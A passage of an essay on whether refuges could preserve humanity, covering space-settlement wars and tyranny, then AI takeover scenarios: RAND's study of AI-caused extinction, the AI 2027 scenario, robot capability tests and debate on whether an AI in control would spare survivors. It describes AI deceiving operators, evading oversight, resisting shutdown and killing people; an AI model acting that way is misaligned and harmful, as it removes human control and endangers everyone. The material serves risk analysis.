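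This uncertainty limits how far the total risk can rise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people could trigger a collapse and, if they can, each settlement has a 1% chance per century of doing so. The average risk per settlement is 0.1%, as in the table. But with 1,000 settlements the total is about 10% rather than 63%, because there is a 90% chance that no settlement could cause a collapse.

If a collapse happened, it would spare only regions so far away that light from it could never reach them. Such regions exist because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. But the Milky Way is only about 100,000 light years across, and gravity holds it together, so a bubble that started anywhere in it would eventually destroy every settlement in the galaxy.

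Fast ships would not necessarily escape the bubble. Two ships that leave Earth in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light move apart at 94% of it, not 140%, as measured from either ship. Light and the bubble could therefore still pass from one to the other, unless the expansion of the universe had first carried the ships out of each other's reach, which would take billions of years.

### War between settlements

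In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), an essay in Nautilus magazine, the philosopher Émile Torres explains how settlements could end up at war even if they all wanted peace. Settlers would alter their bodies and minds, adapt to different environments, and develop their own religions and governments. Over time, settlements would find it harder to understand one another's intentions, and some settlers might even doubt that those elsewhere were conscious. The settlements would then face what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which each arms itself in case of attack and its neighbours, unsure whether the weapons are only for defence, arm too.

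Within a country, people escape the dilemma because a government can punish violence. Torres doubts that any government could do this across space. A signal sent in 2018 to the star Gliese 581, about 20 light years away, would not arrive until 2038. Threats of retaliation might also fail, because with enough settlements the victim might not know who had attacked. A settlement could then strike first only because it feared an attack.

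Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on past empires, that a government can extend about as far as a message travels in three months or an army in six. By that standard, Earth could govern Mars but not a planet around even the nearest star, which is 4.2 light years away. Messages reach Mars within minutes, but enforcement there might still be difficult because a government that missed a launch window would have to wait about two years to send troops.

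#### Asteroids and fast ships as weapons

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it. Deudney fears that this would make a large impact more likely. Ćirković gives the traditional estimate of the risk that an asteroid kills everyone as about 1 in 100 million per year, or 1 in a million per century, and perfect protection could remove no more risk than that. If 100 settlements could each aim such an asteroid at Earth, each would need to have less than a 1 in 100 million chance per century of hitting it to avoid increasing the overall risk of extinction.

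Gottlieb replies that spacecraft from bases across the solar system would also reach dangerous asteroids sooner, so accidental impacts might fall by more than deliberate ones rise. This seems doubtful for asteroids large enough to cause extinction, because they so rarely hit Earth naturally, but it could be true for smaller ones. A better defence of the bases is that they could also be used to stop deliberate attacks. An asteroid ten kilometres across weighs more than a trillion tonnes, so an attacker would probably need years to redirect it, which would give others time to notice and push it back.

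Roy exaggerates in adding that a space shuttle travelling at 10% of the speed of light would be a "planet killer". A 100-tonne ship at that speed would carry about as much energy as 11 billion tonnes of TNT, which is more than all the world's nuclear weapons but thousands of times less than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. It could devastate a region of Earth, but a settlement whose people all depended on a few pressurised buildings would be much easier to destroy than the planet. War might therefore threaten the settlements more than Earth.

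#### Whether distance would keep the peace

Ćirković, replying to Torres, expects wars between stars to be rare. An attacker would arrive after a long journey with only what it had carried, while the defenders could draw on everything in their own system. Plunder would make little sense, because the defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, and billions of stars would be undefended. Ćirković also expects aggression to fade once technology replaces natural selection in shaping people. That would remove one cause of war, but mistrust alone is enough to create the security dilemma.

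Torres warns about weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Ćirković calculates in reply that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy and would take tens of millions of years. But an attacker could kill the people in a galaxy without scattering its stars. The calculation also doesn't apply to vacuum collapse, which would spread by itself once started.

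Matthew Rendall, in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that distance removes the means and the motive for war. Weapons that travel slowly give the target time to prepare, and places that rarely interact have little to fight about. Bolivia and Bhutan, for example, do not go to war with each other, and one theory attributes the small number of wars between South American states to barriers such as the Amazon. Deudney compares the settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", but Rendall replies that bombs matter less if they take a long time to arrive. Even Deudney accepts that beam weapons fast enough for a surprise attack in the inner solar system would be too slow for one farther out.

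Rendall also compares space with the Atlantic, which once made war between Europe and the Americas difficult and probably pointless. That protection ended when better ships let Europeans cross in force. They conquered most of the Americas, and violence and disease destroyed whole societies.

Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, fears that a civilisation might send settlers to another star and, a few million years later, find their better-armed descendants arriving to take Earth. Harry accepts that spreading out protects humanity from a single astronomical disaster, but considers such disasters predictable, unlike the development of civilisations. He concludes that splitting up would create a greater danger than the astronomical one it removed.

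That conclusion does not follow, because an unpredictable event can still be unlikely, and Harry doesn't calculate either risk. He also compares the danger of splitting up only with the danger from astronomical events, although settlements might also protect humanity from wars and pandemics on Earth. He would prefer that everyone stay on Earth and eventually block out the ageing Sun with a giant shade, while lasers provide artificial daylight. He says life on Earth could die within hours if the shade failed. He proposes keeping a spare ready, but everyone would still depend on one system.

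The two sides are partly arguing about different distances. Ćirković's best arguments concern wars between star systems, while Deudney's book is largely about the solar system, where weapons could arrive much sooner. To argue that war could threaten all of humanity, Deudney and Torres must assume that weapons can reach every settlement, that attackers can overcome defenders, and that someone will be frightened or fanatical enough to strike. Ćirković and Rendall must assume that defenders will keep their advantage against weapons not yet invented, or that some settlements will stay out of reach as ships improve.

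Neither the case for settlements nor the case against them can rely on how a typical settlement would behave. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) warn against a similar mistake, the "monocultural fallacy", in explanations of why people have found no aliens. The explanation that aliens prefer to stay at home, for example, fails unless every alien species does so. Among human settlements, a single reckless one would be enough to start a vacuum collapse, though if defence works, humanity would survive a war as long as one settlement was careful.

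### Tyranny and fixed values

A permanent tyranny could ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. Roy points to North Korea, whose people he thinks cannot overthrow their government without outside pressure. A similar government that ruled the whole Earth would face no outside pressure. Roy suggests that independent settlements on Mars or in the asteroid belt could provide that pressure.

Deudney fears that expansion into space could help create such a government. A country that controlled Earth's orbit could strike anywhere within minutes and give orders to all the others. Roy answers that countries can already deliver nuclear weapons without space. But several rival countries have those weapons, and a monopoly in orbit would be more dangerous than the present balance.

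Settlements could also become tyrannies. One saboteur could let out the air and kill everyone, which would give rulers a reason to watch everybody, so Deudney expects some settlements to turn into what Roy calls "micro-totalitarian states". Gottlieb thinks people should not judge life in space by the freedoms they are used to on Earth, especially in the early years. But rulers who control the air supply might keep their emergency powers long after the emergency ends.

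A tyranny confined to one small town would be terrible for its residents, but it would threaten humanity's future only if it spread. Conquest is the most obvious way, though it would be as difficult as any other war across space. Tyranny might spread more easily through migration, since settlers take their laws and beliefs with them, and ten towns founded by one tyranny could all begin as tyrannies. Ćirković argues that beings that aimed to build spaceships would outcompete beings with a goal as pointless as making paperclips, and would fill the universe with their own values. He means this as reassurance that absurd values would die out, but by the same reasoning, the values that spread furthest would be those that favour expansion, and these could be cruel.

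Values can also spread by example. A government on another world might copy a method of control that seemed to work. Ćirković expects ideologies to spread through broadcasts rather than invasions, and people to get better at resisting them, much as defences against computer viruses have improved. Because some settlements might resist such ideologies or refuse to listen, tyranny fits Ord's description of a partly correlated risk, unlike vacuum collapse, which no settlement could block.

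Gottlieb imagines a society that gradually banishes art, science and recreation, until later generations no longer know what they have lost. Even if nobody suffered, losing most of what matters in this way would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent everywhere. A single settlement that had kept its libraries and freedom could show the others that another way of life was possible.

#### The price of preventing shared disasters

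The safest way to stop settlements from destroying one another might be to put them all under one authority. JordanStone thinks the authority would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster, and be able to stop anyone from taking one. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow. JordanStone admits this sounds authoritarian and hopes a long period of reflection before humanity leaves the solar system might produce something better.

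Ćirković considers this kind of control a danger in itself. He argues that people on Earth will also become more diverse as they change their bodies and minds, so anyone who wants to prevent diversity in space to keep the peace would have to suppress it there too. In his view, attempts to force people to be alike have caused history's worst atrocities.

Ord's suggestions would leave settlements more freedom. A common constitution could ban attacks, the weapons needed for them, and improper seizures of territory. Some settlements could choose simple technology, and others could consist only of machines that collect energy. These measures would reduce the number of places able to start a shared disaster, though someone would still have to check that settlements followed the rules.

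Whether a powerful common authority would be worth the danger depends on how many settlements there are. Suppose it cut each settlement's chance of starting a shared disaster from 0.1% per century to one in a million, but had a 5% chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny. With 1,000 settlements, the total risk per century would fall from 63% to about 5%, but with ten, it would rise from 1% to about 5%.

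## AI attacks that some isolated people might survive

Beckstead put runaway AI among the disasters that would kill people in a refuge along with everyone else, but whether it would depends on how the attack works. If an AI, or people using one, must rely on existing kinds of weapons and breakdowns, a refuge faces a familiar hazard such as disease or famine, and people who stay out of reach may survive.

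### RAND's three cases

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues tried to refute their starting hypothesis, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors.

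One good scenario would refute a hypothesis like this by showing that extinction is possible, though not that it is likely. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the team looked at only three methods (nuclear weapons, disease and climate damage) and a capable AI might have others.

#### Nuclear weapons

The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. RAND judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. If the AI spread them evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each would have to kill everyone within about 60 kilometres, but a large modern warhead flattens ordinary houses only out to about five kilometres. Fallout travels further, but RAND found that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Burning the places with the most fuel would also produce less ash than the impact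 that killed the dinosaurs.

Launching the weapons would be difficult too. An AI could cause a launch if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make them, or if it broke into the control systems. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND concluded that strict safeguards prevent this "at present" but that closer links between AI and nuclear command could change that. The argument about survivors is more useful for judging refuges because it does not depend on the safeguards.

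If an AI attacked with nuclear weapons, a refuge would need the same food and warmth as in any nuclear winter, but the safest places might be different. Australia and New Zealand do well in the crop models partly because the modelled wars happen in the Northern Hemisphere. An attacker that wanted everyone dead could keep some warheads for those two countries. This strengthens the case for small, hidden food stores, which add little in an ordinary nuclear war.

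#### Disease

RAND took disease more seriously. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill 99.99994%. RAND thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. It thought the main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way.

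Adding more diseases would do little to overcome this obstacle. If three diseases each killed 99% of people, and surviving one made no difference to the chance of surviving the next, only about 8,200 people would live through all three. But the same isolation protects a community from all three, so a million people in communities that admit nobody would all survive unless one of the diseases could reach them through animals or the environment.

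Vermeer writes that communities would "inevitably" isolate themselves in such a pandemic. That is too confident, given how badly some islands did against COVID-19. The claim is much easier to defend for people who are already isolated, such as uncontacted groups and submarine crews at sea.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND could not determine whether disease was likely to cause extinction, but did not rule it out. The study also considered combined attacks, in which a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered. Such strikes would endanger a city that had closed its borders, but would work less well against villages, since India alone has more than 600,000.

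#### Heat

RAND judged that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND found that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable. It called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted by The Sociable, though it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

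Isolation gives no protection from heat, and no existing refuge could outlast it. But making so much gas in secret would be hard. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that air samples showed new emissions of a banned gas, even though these were only about 13,000 tonnes a year. If someone made 300 million tonnes over ten years and 1% leaked, the leaks each year would be more than 20 times as large.

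### What the attacker would need

RAND concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had all four of these:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the power to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had judged existing systems incapable of making humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. Axios also noted recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so this judgement may soon be out of date.

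An AI that isn't trying to cause human extinction might still kill billions of people to stop them from interfering with it. It would then have little reason to pursue a few hundred people on a remote island who could not threaten it. Their survival would prevent extinction, but they might never get the rest of the world back.

For a refuge, the most important item on RAND's list is the AI's ability to keep operating without people, because it determines how long the attack can last. RAND expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations need operators and fuel, and data centres need replacement parts. Human attackers who used an AI would also lose it once the electricity failed.

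A refuge may only have to hold out until the attacking AI's machines break down. For example, an AI might be left with a solar farm and 1,000 robots. If half the working robots break down each year and nothing can repair them, about one is left after ten years. If the robots can repair one another and make new parts, breakdowns need not limit how long the attack lasts.

### What robots could do in November 2026

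Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could control a simulated humanoid robot. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model practised five times, kept its notes and code, and then made ten scored attempts in new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded most often, in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher, and none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

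AI models are also quickly getting better at operating real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which AI models operated two-armed robots and attempted each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before in these tests.

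Factories get better results by giving robots a narrow job. Google DeepMind tried its new Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the right order. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate, but notes that the company did not disclose the number or length of the trials.

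Even a 96% success rate may be too low for unsupervised repairs. If a job has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 44% of the time. The robot can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a bracket, but cracking a seal in a power station may cause a new breakdown.

None of these tests involved robots maintaining a power station, let alone making computer chips. So in late 2026, an AI that killed the people who maintain its hardware would probably not last long. But the tests show how soon that could change. Earlier in the year, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, though they could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller.

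Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that the best system's odds of beating an older robot model rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. If the three-month pace held, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and most tasks with real robots remained unsolved. Still, anyone planning a refuge that will take five years to build should allow for the possibility that robots may be more capable by then.

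### An AI that could afford to wait

The Existential Risk Observatory, a public-awareness group, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), arguing that RAND had no reason to assume a future AI would use only three methods. Its stronger objection was that an AI could take control without killing everyone, then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter on the piece added that the AI would have no need to hurry, since it might have billions of years.

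The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered, so roughly one death per 8,000 inhabitants was enough. The example supports the claim that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extinction, but it is weaker evidence that control would last. Germany relied on Dutch officials and workers to run the country, and lost it within five years to outside armies. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside army, but at first it would still depend on people to keep its machines working.

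An AI already in control could more easily meet the requirements on RAND's list. It would no longer need to hide, and it could have people run the power stations and build robots until the robots could replace them. The AI in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, similarly waits for robots before it attacks. RAND treats independence from people as a requirement for causing human extinction, and an AI in control could spend decades acquiring it.

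Isolated communities would also lose much of their protection. The table gives the chance that a hidden community remains undiscovered if an AI keeps searching and has the same chance of finding it every year.

| Chance of being found each year | Still hidden after 2 years | After 50 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 8% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 98% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 95% | 37% |

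Even a poorly hidden community will probably survive if the AI's power and robots fail after two years, but a very well hidden one will probably not survive a search that lasts 1,000 years. An AI with better sensors would find people sooner, and one that stopped looking might never find them.

A reader of the Observatory's piece complained that it judged RAND's study by a different question from the one RAND had set out to examine, which was whether particular methods could kill everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but it also shows how narrow the result is. RAND's point about isolated communities holds when the attacker has to succeed before its own machines fail or people stop it. It offers little reassurance about lasting control, in which an AI holds power over the world and people can no longer take it back.

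### Disasters that stop well short of extinction

Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that describes both dangers as possible but unlikely causes of extinction this century. If killing everyone is as hard as RAND found, an AI-assisted attack would be far more likely to leave millions of survivors. P(E) is then small, and a refuge matters mainly for protecting its own people and helping other survivors recover.

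#### A pandemic or war

According to ABC News, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its AI for research that could have led to biological weapons. A disease designed with AI would still have to reach its victims, so closed communities would help as they do in any pandemic. But AI might make such attacks more frequent. If each outbreak has a one in six chance of coinciding with the yearly change of residents in Jebari's refuge, the chance that at least one of five outbreaks does so is 60%.

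Islands that close only after an alarm need to hear about the disease in time. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of exercises about an AI-assisted pandemic and proposes better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help everyone else, so they are probably better to fund first than another bunker.

If an AI helped to start a nuclear war between countries, remote places with surplus food would again be the best refuges.

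#### Months without power or networks

An AI, or people using one, might shut down electricity and communications over a large area. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by closing switches by hand at substations. An attack that damaged large transformers would be much harder to recover from, because manufacturers build them to order and delivery can take years.

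Most deaths in a long blackout would come from the failures that follow, as pumps stop supplying water, filling stations can't pump fuel, and medicines spoil. Farming villages with wells and local food would cope far better than cities, and uncontacted peoples might not be affected at all. A region with its own hydroelectric dams would also cope far better if its engineers could run the dams without outside software.

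A sealed bunker is poorly suited to this hazard because the air outside remains safe to breathe and the occupants depend on pumps and fans more than villagers do. Giving ordinary towns hand pumps, spare transformers and printed instructions would cost less and would also help after a war, although no town could stock every part of a modern grid.

An AI that destroyed the grid might cut off its own electricity. Unless it had a separate supply it could maintain, causing a worldwide blackout would be risky for it. People using AI to attack one country would have less reason to hold back, because their computers could be elsewhere.

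#### A refuge that runs on networked software

Distance does little to protect a refuge whose doors, pumps and air filters are controlled through an outside network. Connected backups can fail together, as the shipping company Maersk learned in 2017 when malicious software called NotPetya spread through its computers. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the software wiped all but one of about 150 servers holding copies of the records that controlled access to Maersk's network. The remaining server, in Ghana, had been taken offline by a power cut before the attack, and Maersk used its copy to rebuild the network.

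If ten bunkers installed updates from one supplier, an attacker could stop the air supply in all of them by corrupting a single update. RAND has warned that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, which might then turn a refuge's own repair and farming robots against the people inside.

Waiting a few months before installing each update would give others time to discover an obvious fault, but a patient attacker could delay the harm for longer. It would be safer to cut the control systems off from outside networks, keep spare copies of the software, and make sure residents can work the doors and valves by hand. They could still listen to the radio, as long as nothing they received could change how the machines behaved.

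Refuge residents would also have to decide which messages to believe. An AI could fake a government broadcast saying it was safe to come out. It could also fake the hospital reports or share prices used as signals to lock a refuge. Residents who can test the air and check for signs of disease themselves are harder to fool than those who depend on outside news.

#### Turmoil around powerful AI

Powerful AI could cause violence even if it never attacked anyone. Governments might fight over it, steal it or try to destroy the laboratories that build it. Most people would be safest far from likely targets with enough stored food and water for weeks or months, and they would not need to repopulate the Earth.

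Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, seems to have had this kind of danger in mind when he talked about a bunker. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to Hao, the scientists would need protection because governments would badly want the technology they had built. Sutskever added that entering the bunker would be optional.

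A bunker designed to protect the people who worked most closely with an AI system from other people would be badly suited to surviving an attack by the AI itself. The occupants would probably want to keep using the system inside, and it might already have read the building plans.

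## Whether anyone on Earth could stay out of reach of an AI in control

Once a misaligned AI has lasting control, nobody outside a refuge will defeat it, and the danger doesn't fade by itself. Soot falls out of the air, cobalt-60 decays, and a germ that lives only in people dies out once it has nobody left to infect. By contrast, an AI in control could add sensors every year, learn from each group it had at first missed, and change the land, air and water that survivors depend on. If its robots could repair and replace one another, survivors could not count on its machines breaking down.

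### What time does to a small yearly risk

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the AI finds a refuge or makes the refuge's surroundings unlivable. The table shows the refuge's chance of survival if this risk stays the same, shrinks by a fiftieth each year, or grows by a fiftieth each year.

| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1% and shrinks | 65% | 61% |
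| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Starts at 1% and grows | 4% | Practically zero |

If the risk shrinks over time, its total is limited, so people who survive the first century or two will probably survive after that. Refuges suit this kind of danger. With a constant risk, a group that has survived a century still has only a 37% chance of surviving another. The growing risk reaches 100% after about 230 years.

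These figures support Beckstead's view that a refuge could not survive a runaway AI, even if the AI had a lot of trouble finding it. Better hiding places would remove only part of the risk. If half of the 1% annual risk comes from the AI's search and half from changes to the environment, a refuge that nobody could ever find would have a 61% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

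### Three ways to lose the survivors

#### Deliberate search

An AI with a large industry could search the Earth's surface quickly. Ten thousand drones, each flying at 100 kilometres an hour and photographing a strip one kilometre wide, would cover all the world's land in about 150 hours. The photographs would show fields, clearings and smoke. Researchers already use satellite images to monitor the villages of uncontacted peoples in the Amazon, so these groups might be among the easiest to find, even though they have the best chance of surviving many other catastrophes.

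A bunker is harder to see, but it gives off heat. The bodies of 150 people produce about 15 kilowatts. Growing all their food under lamps would add about a megawatt, if they used as much electricity per person as Turyshev's space settlers. Stored food produces almost no heat but runs out, so the refuges that could last longest are also the easiest to detect.

Submarines can hide their heat in the sea. But the scenario *AI 2027* describes underwater drones that find and follow nuclear submarines, and suggests that a few thousand drones might be enough to do this.

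An AI might not have to search for a refuge, because somebody designed it, supplied it and paid for it. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI takes only a few months to learn nearly everything important going on in the US government. Such an AI would probably also know about any secret bunkers.

#### Cut supplies

An AI that controlled the world's factories and ports could make many refuges fail by not supplying them. New Zealand would still need diesel and machine parts, and people living in shelters with filtered air would still need replacement fans. A hidden group could not order supplies without revealing that it existed.

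Only self-sufficient communities could withstand a blockade. Uncontacted peoples come closest to being out of an AI's reach, since they need nothing from outside, but they live in the open and have no defence against drones or a change in the climate.

#### The side effects of growth

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, argues that an AI's industry would threaten survivors more than its weapons would. It responds to a common view among participants in a forecasting tournament, who thought an AI would find it extremely difficult to kill all but 5,000 people. Some added that an AI might leave remote groups alone because they posed no threat. The article accepts that an AI might not hunt these groups, but argues that its industry, if it kept growing, would eventually cover the land, overheat the planet or take it apart for materials.

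This could happen quickly. Humanity uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. Solar panels typically produce about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so supplying that much would take about 500,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Spain. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully independent robot economy would double in size about once a year. If the area of panels doubled at that rate, they would cover almost as much land as Russia after five years and 86% of all land after eight. A village thousands of kilometres from the nearest panel could therefore lose its fields within three years.

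Power from nuclear fusion or satellites would take up less land but add heat. After about 12 and a half doublings, the industry would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by roughly 50°C, not counting further changes the warming would cause, such as more water vapour in the air. No refuge on Earth could then keep its occupants cool for long.

An AI might have no reason to grow this much, or it might build mostly in space, but the survivors would have no control over either.

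#### Whether being harmless would help

*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, a forum post that argues for preparing anyway, suggests buying a good boat or moving somewhere with no valuable ores. According to the post, an AI would ignore people who aren't trying to build a rival AI, as a god would ignore ants. A reader replied that people kill many ants, and that humans would survive only if they were valuable to the AI or if killing them took more resources than they used up.

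Staying harmless also conflicts with the purpose of a refuge, which is to make recovery possible. An AI might tolerate a few hundred people with hand tools but act against them as soon as they built a power station or a computer. In that case, they could survive only by giving up on recovery.

### The survivors in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the one the group found more plausible, an American company fears losing its lead over China, so it keeps using an AI that has shown signs of working against it. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to regain control, but few of them realise it.

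For the next two and a half years, the AI helps cure most diseases and end poverty while it directs the construction of robot factories. In mid-2030 its successor, Consensus-1, runs out of room to expand. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines".

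With this timing, most shelters would fail before the drones arrived, because nobody would have a reason to enter an emergency shelter in 2028 or 2029, when the news was mostly good. A permanently occupied refuge like Jebari's might keep out the disease, but the AI would have had years to find it.

In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, explained that the AI waits so long in order to be extremely confident that its robots can run everything without people, and that it loses very little by waiting. He added that the authors didn't feel strongly about the exact number of years.

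#### What the authors have said since

Lifland puts the chance that an AI in control would kill everyone below 50%, and says many of the scenario's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's industry only slightly, and he suggests that the AI could move them all to Antarctica. In the scenario itself, robots scan the brains of the dead for possible revival, and a note there reads, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died."

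The forecasts behind the scenario have also shifted, first later and then earlier. When the scenario came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought there was an even chance that AI would outperform top experts at almost all mental work by 2028. He later moved this to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his estimate for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. If that pace held throughout, the attack would come in 2031 or 2032 instead of 2030.

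Kokotajlo still considers the danger very high. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. *AI 2040*, the group's next scenario, is a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the United States and China agree to postpone AI that far exceeds human ability from 2030 to 2040. The group gives this plan or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%.

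### Why an AI might let people live

The main argument that an AI in control would spare people is that doing so would take almost none of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For an AI that could eventually use the resources of many galaxies, such a delay would probably mean losing less than a billionth of the total, so even a slight preference for human survival could be enough for it to keep people alive.

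Greenblatt thinks the AI might have that preference because its training made it care about people a little, or because it expects something in return, for example from aliens who would reward it for keeping humanity alive. In more speculative versions of the second reason, the AI tries to satisfy beings it can never contact, whose wishes it has to predict, or it suspects that it is in a simulation whose creators will judge how it treats people.

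On these assumptions, Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die if a misaligned AI took over, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks people would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources to protect the wishes of weaker beings, so it would not be strange if an AI did something similar.

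#### The objections

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that a capable enough AI could turn the materials people are made of into better trading partners. He compares people with cows and horses. People keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn a cow's materials into something more useful. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1918 but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars replaced most of them. People keep many of the remaining horses because they like them.

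In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for two decades, argued against expecting an AI that wanted to capture sunlight to leave the Earth its share just because it would lose very little by doing so. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and the owner of such a fortune does not give $77 to everyone who asks.

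Much of this dispute depends on what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. If it reserves a tiny share of its resources for them, that share is easily enough for them to survive. But it might instead rank human survival below its other uses for matter and energy and reserve nothing, as a shopper who likes peaches much more than apples may buy no apples. A billionth of everything it could reach might be a whole galaxy, which it might prefer to use for something else.

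Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. A reader of his piece put the figure at no more than 10% to 15%, arguing that if training had made an AI care about people in a way they would welcome, it probably would not have taken over in the first place. This is a reasonable objection to relying on training, but it does little to rule out trade as a motive. Nobody has evidence that could settle either question, so Greenblatt's 25% is better treated as a reason to doubt that extinction is certain than as a measurement.

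#### What this leaves for a refuge

If an AI chooses to let people live, they survive because of that choice rather than because of a refuge. People in Paris would benefit from the choice as much as people in a mine. In the notation used earlier, the choice reduces P(E), the chance that everyone outside dies, but doesn't raise q, the refuge's chance of surviving if they do.

Hiding could even be a disadvantage, because an AI could not rescue a group it didn't know about. Greenblatt imagines that an AI might move people into shelters before it boiled the oceans.

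In Greenblatt's breakdown of the 25%, about 15 points come from industrial growth and another 4 from an AI that wants to kill people or do something as bad to them. A refuge offers little protection from either. The remaining 5 or so come from killing during the takeover. A refuge might survive that stage, but its people would stay alive only if the AI then left them alone.

### Making an attack too risky

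In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the AI in the *AI 2027* scenario wins too easily. He points out that the leading AI becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet the scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to put air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

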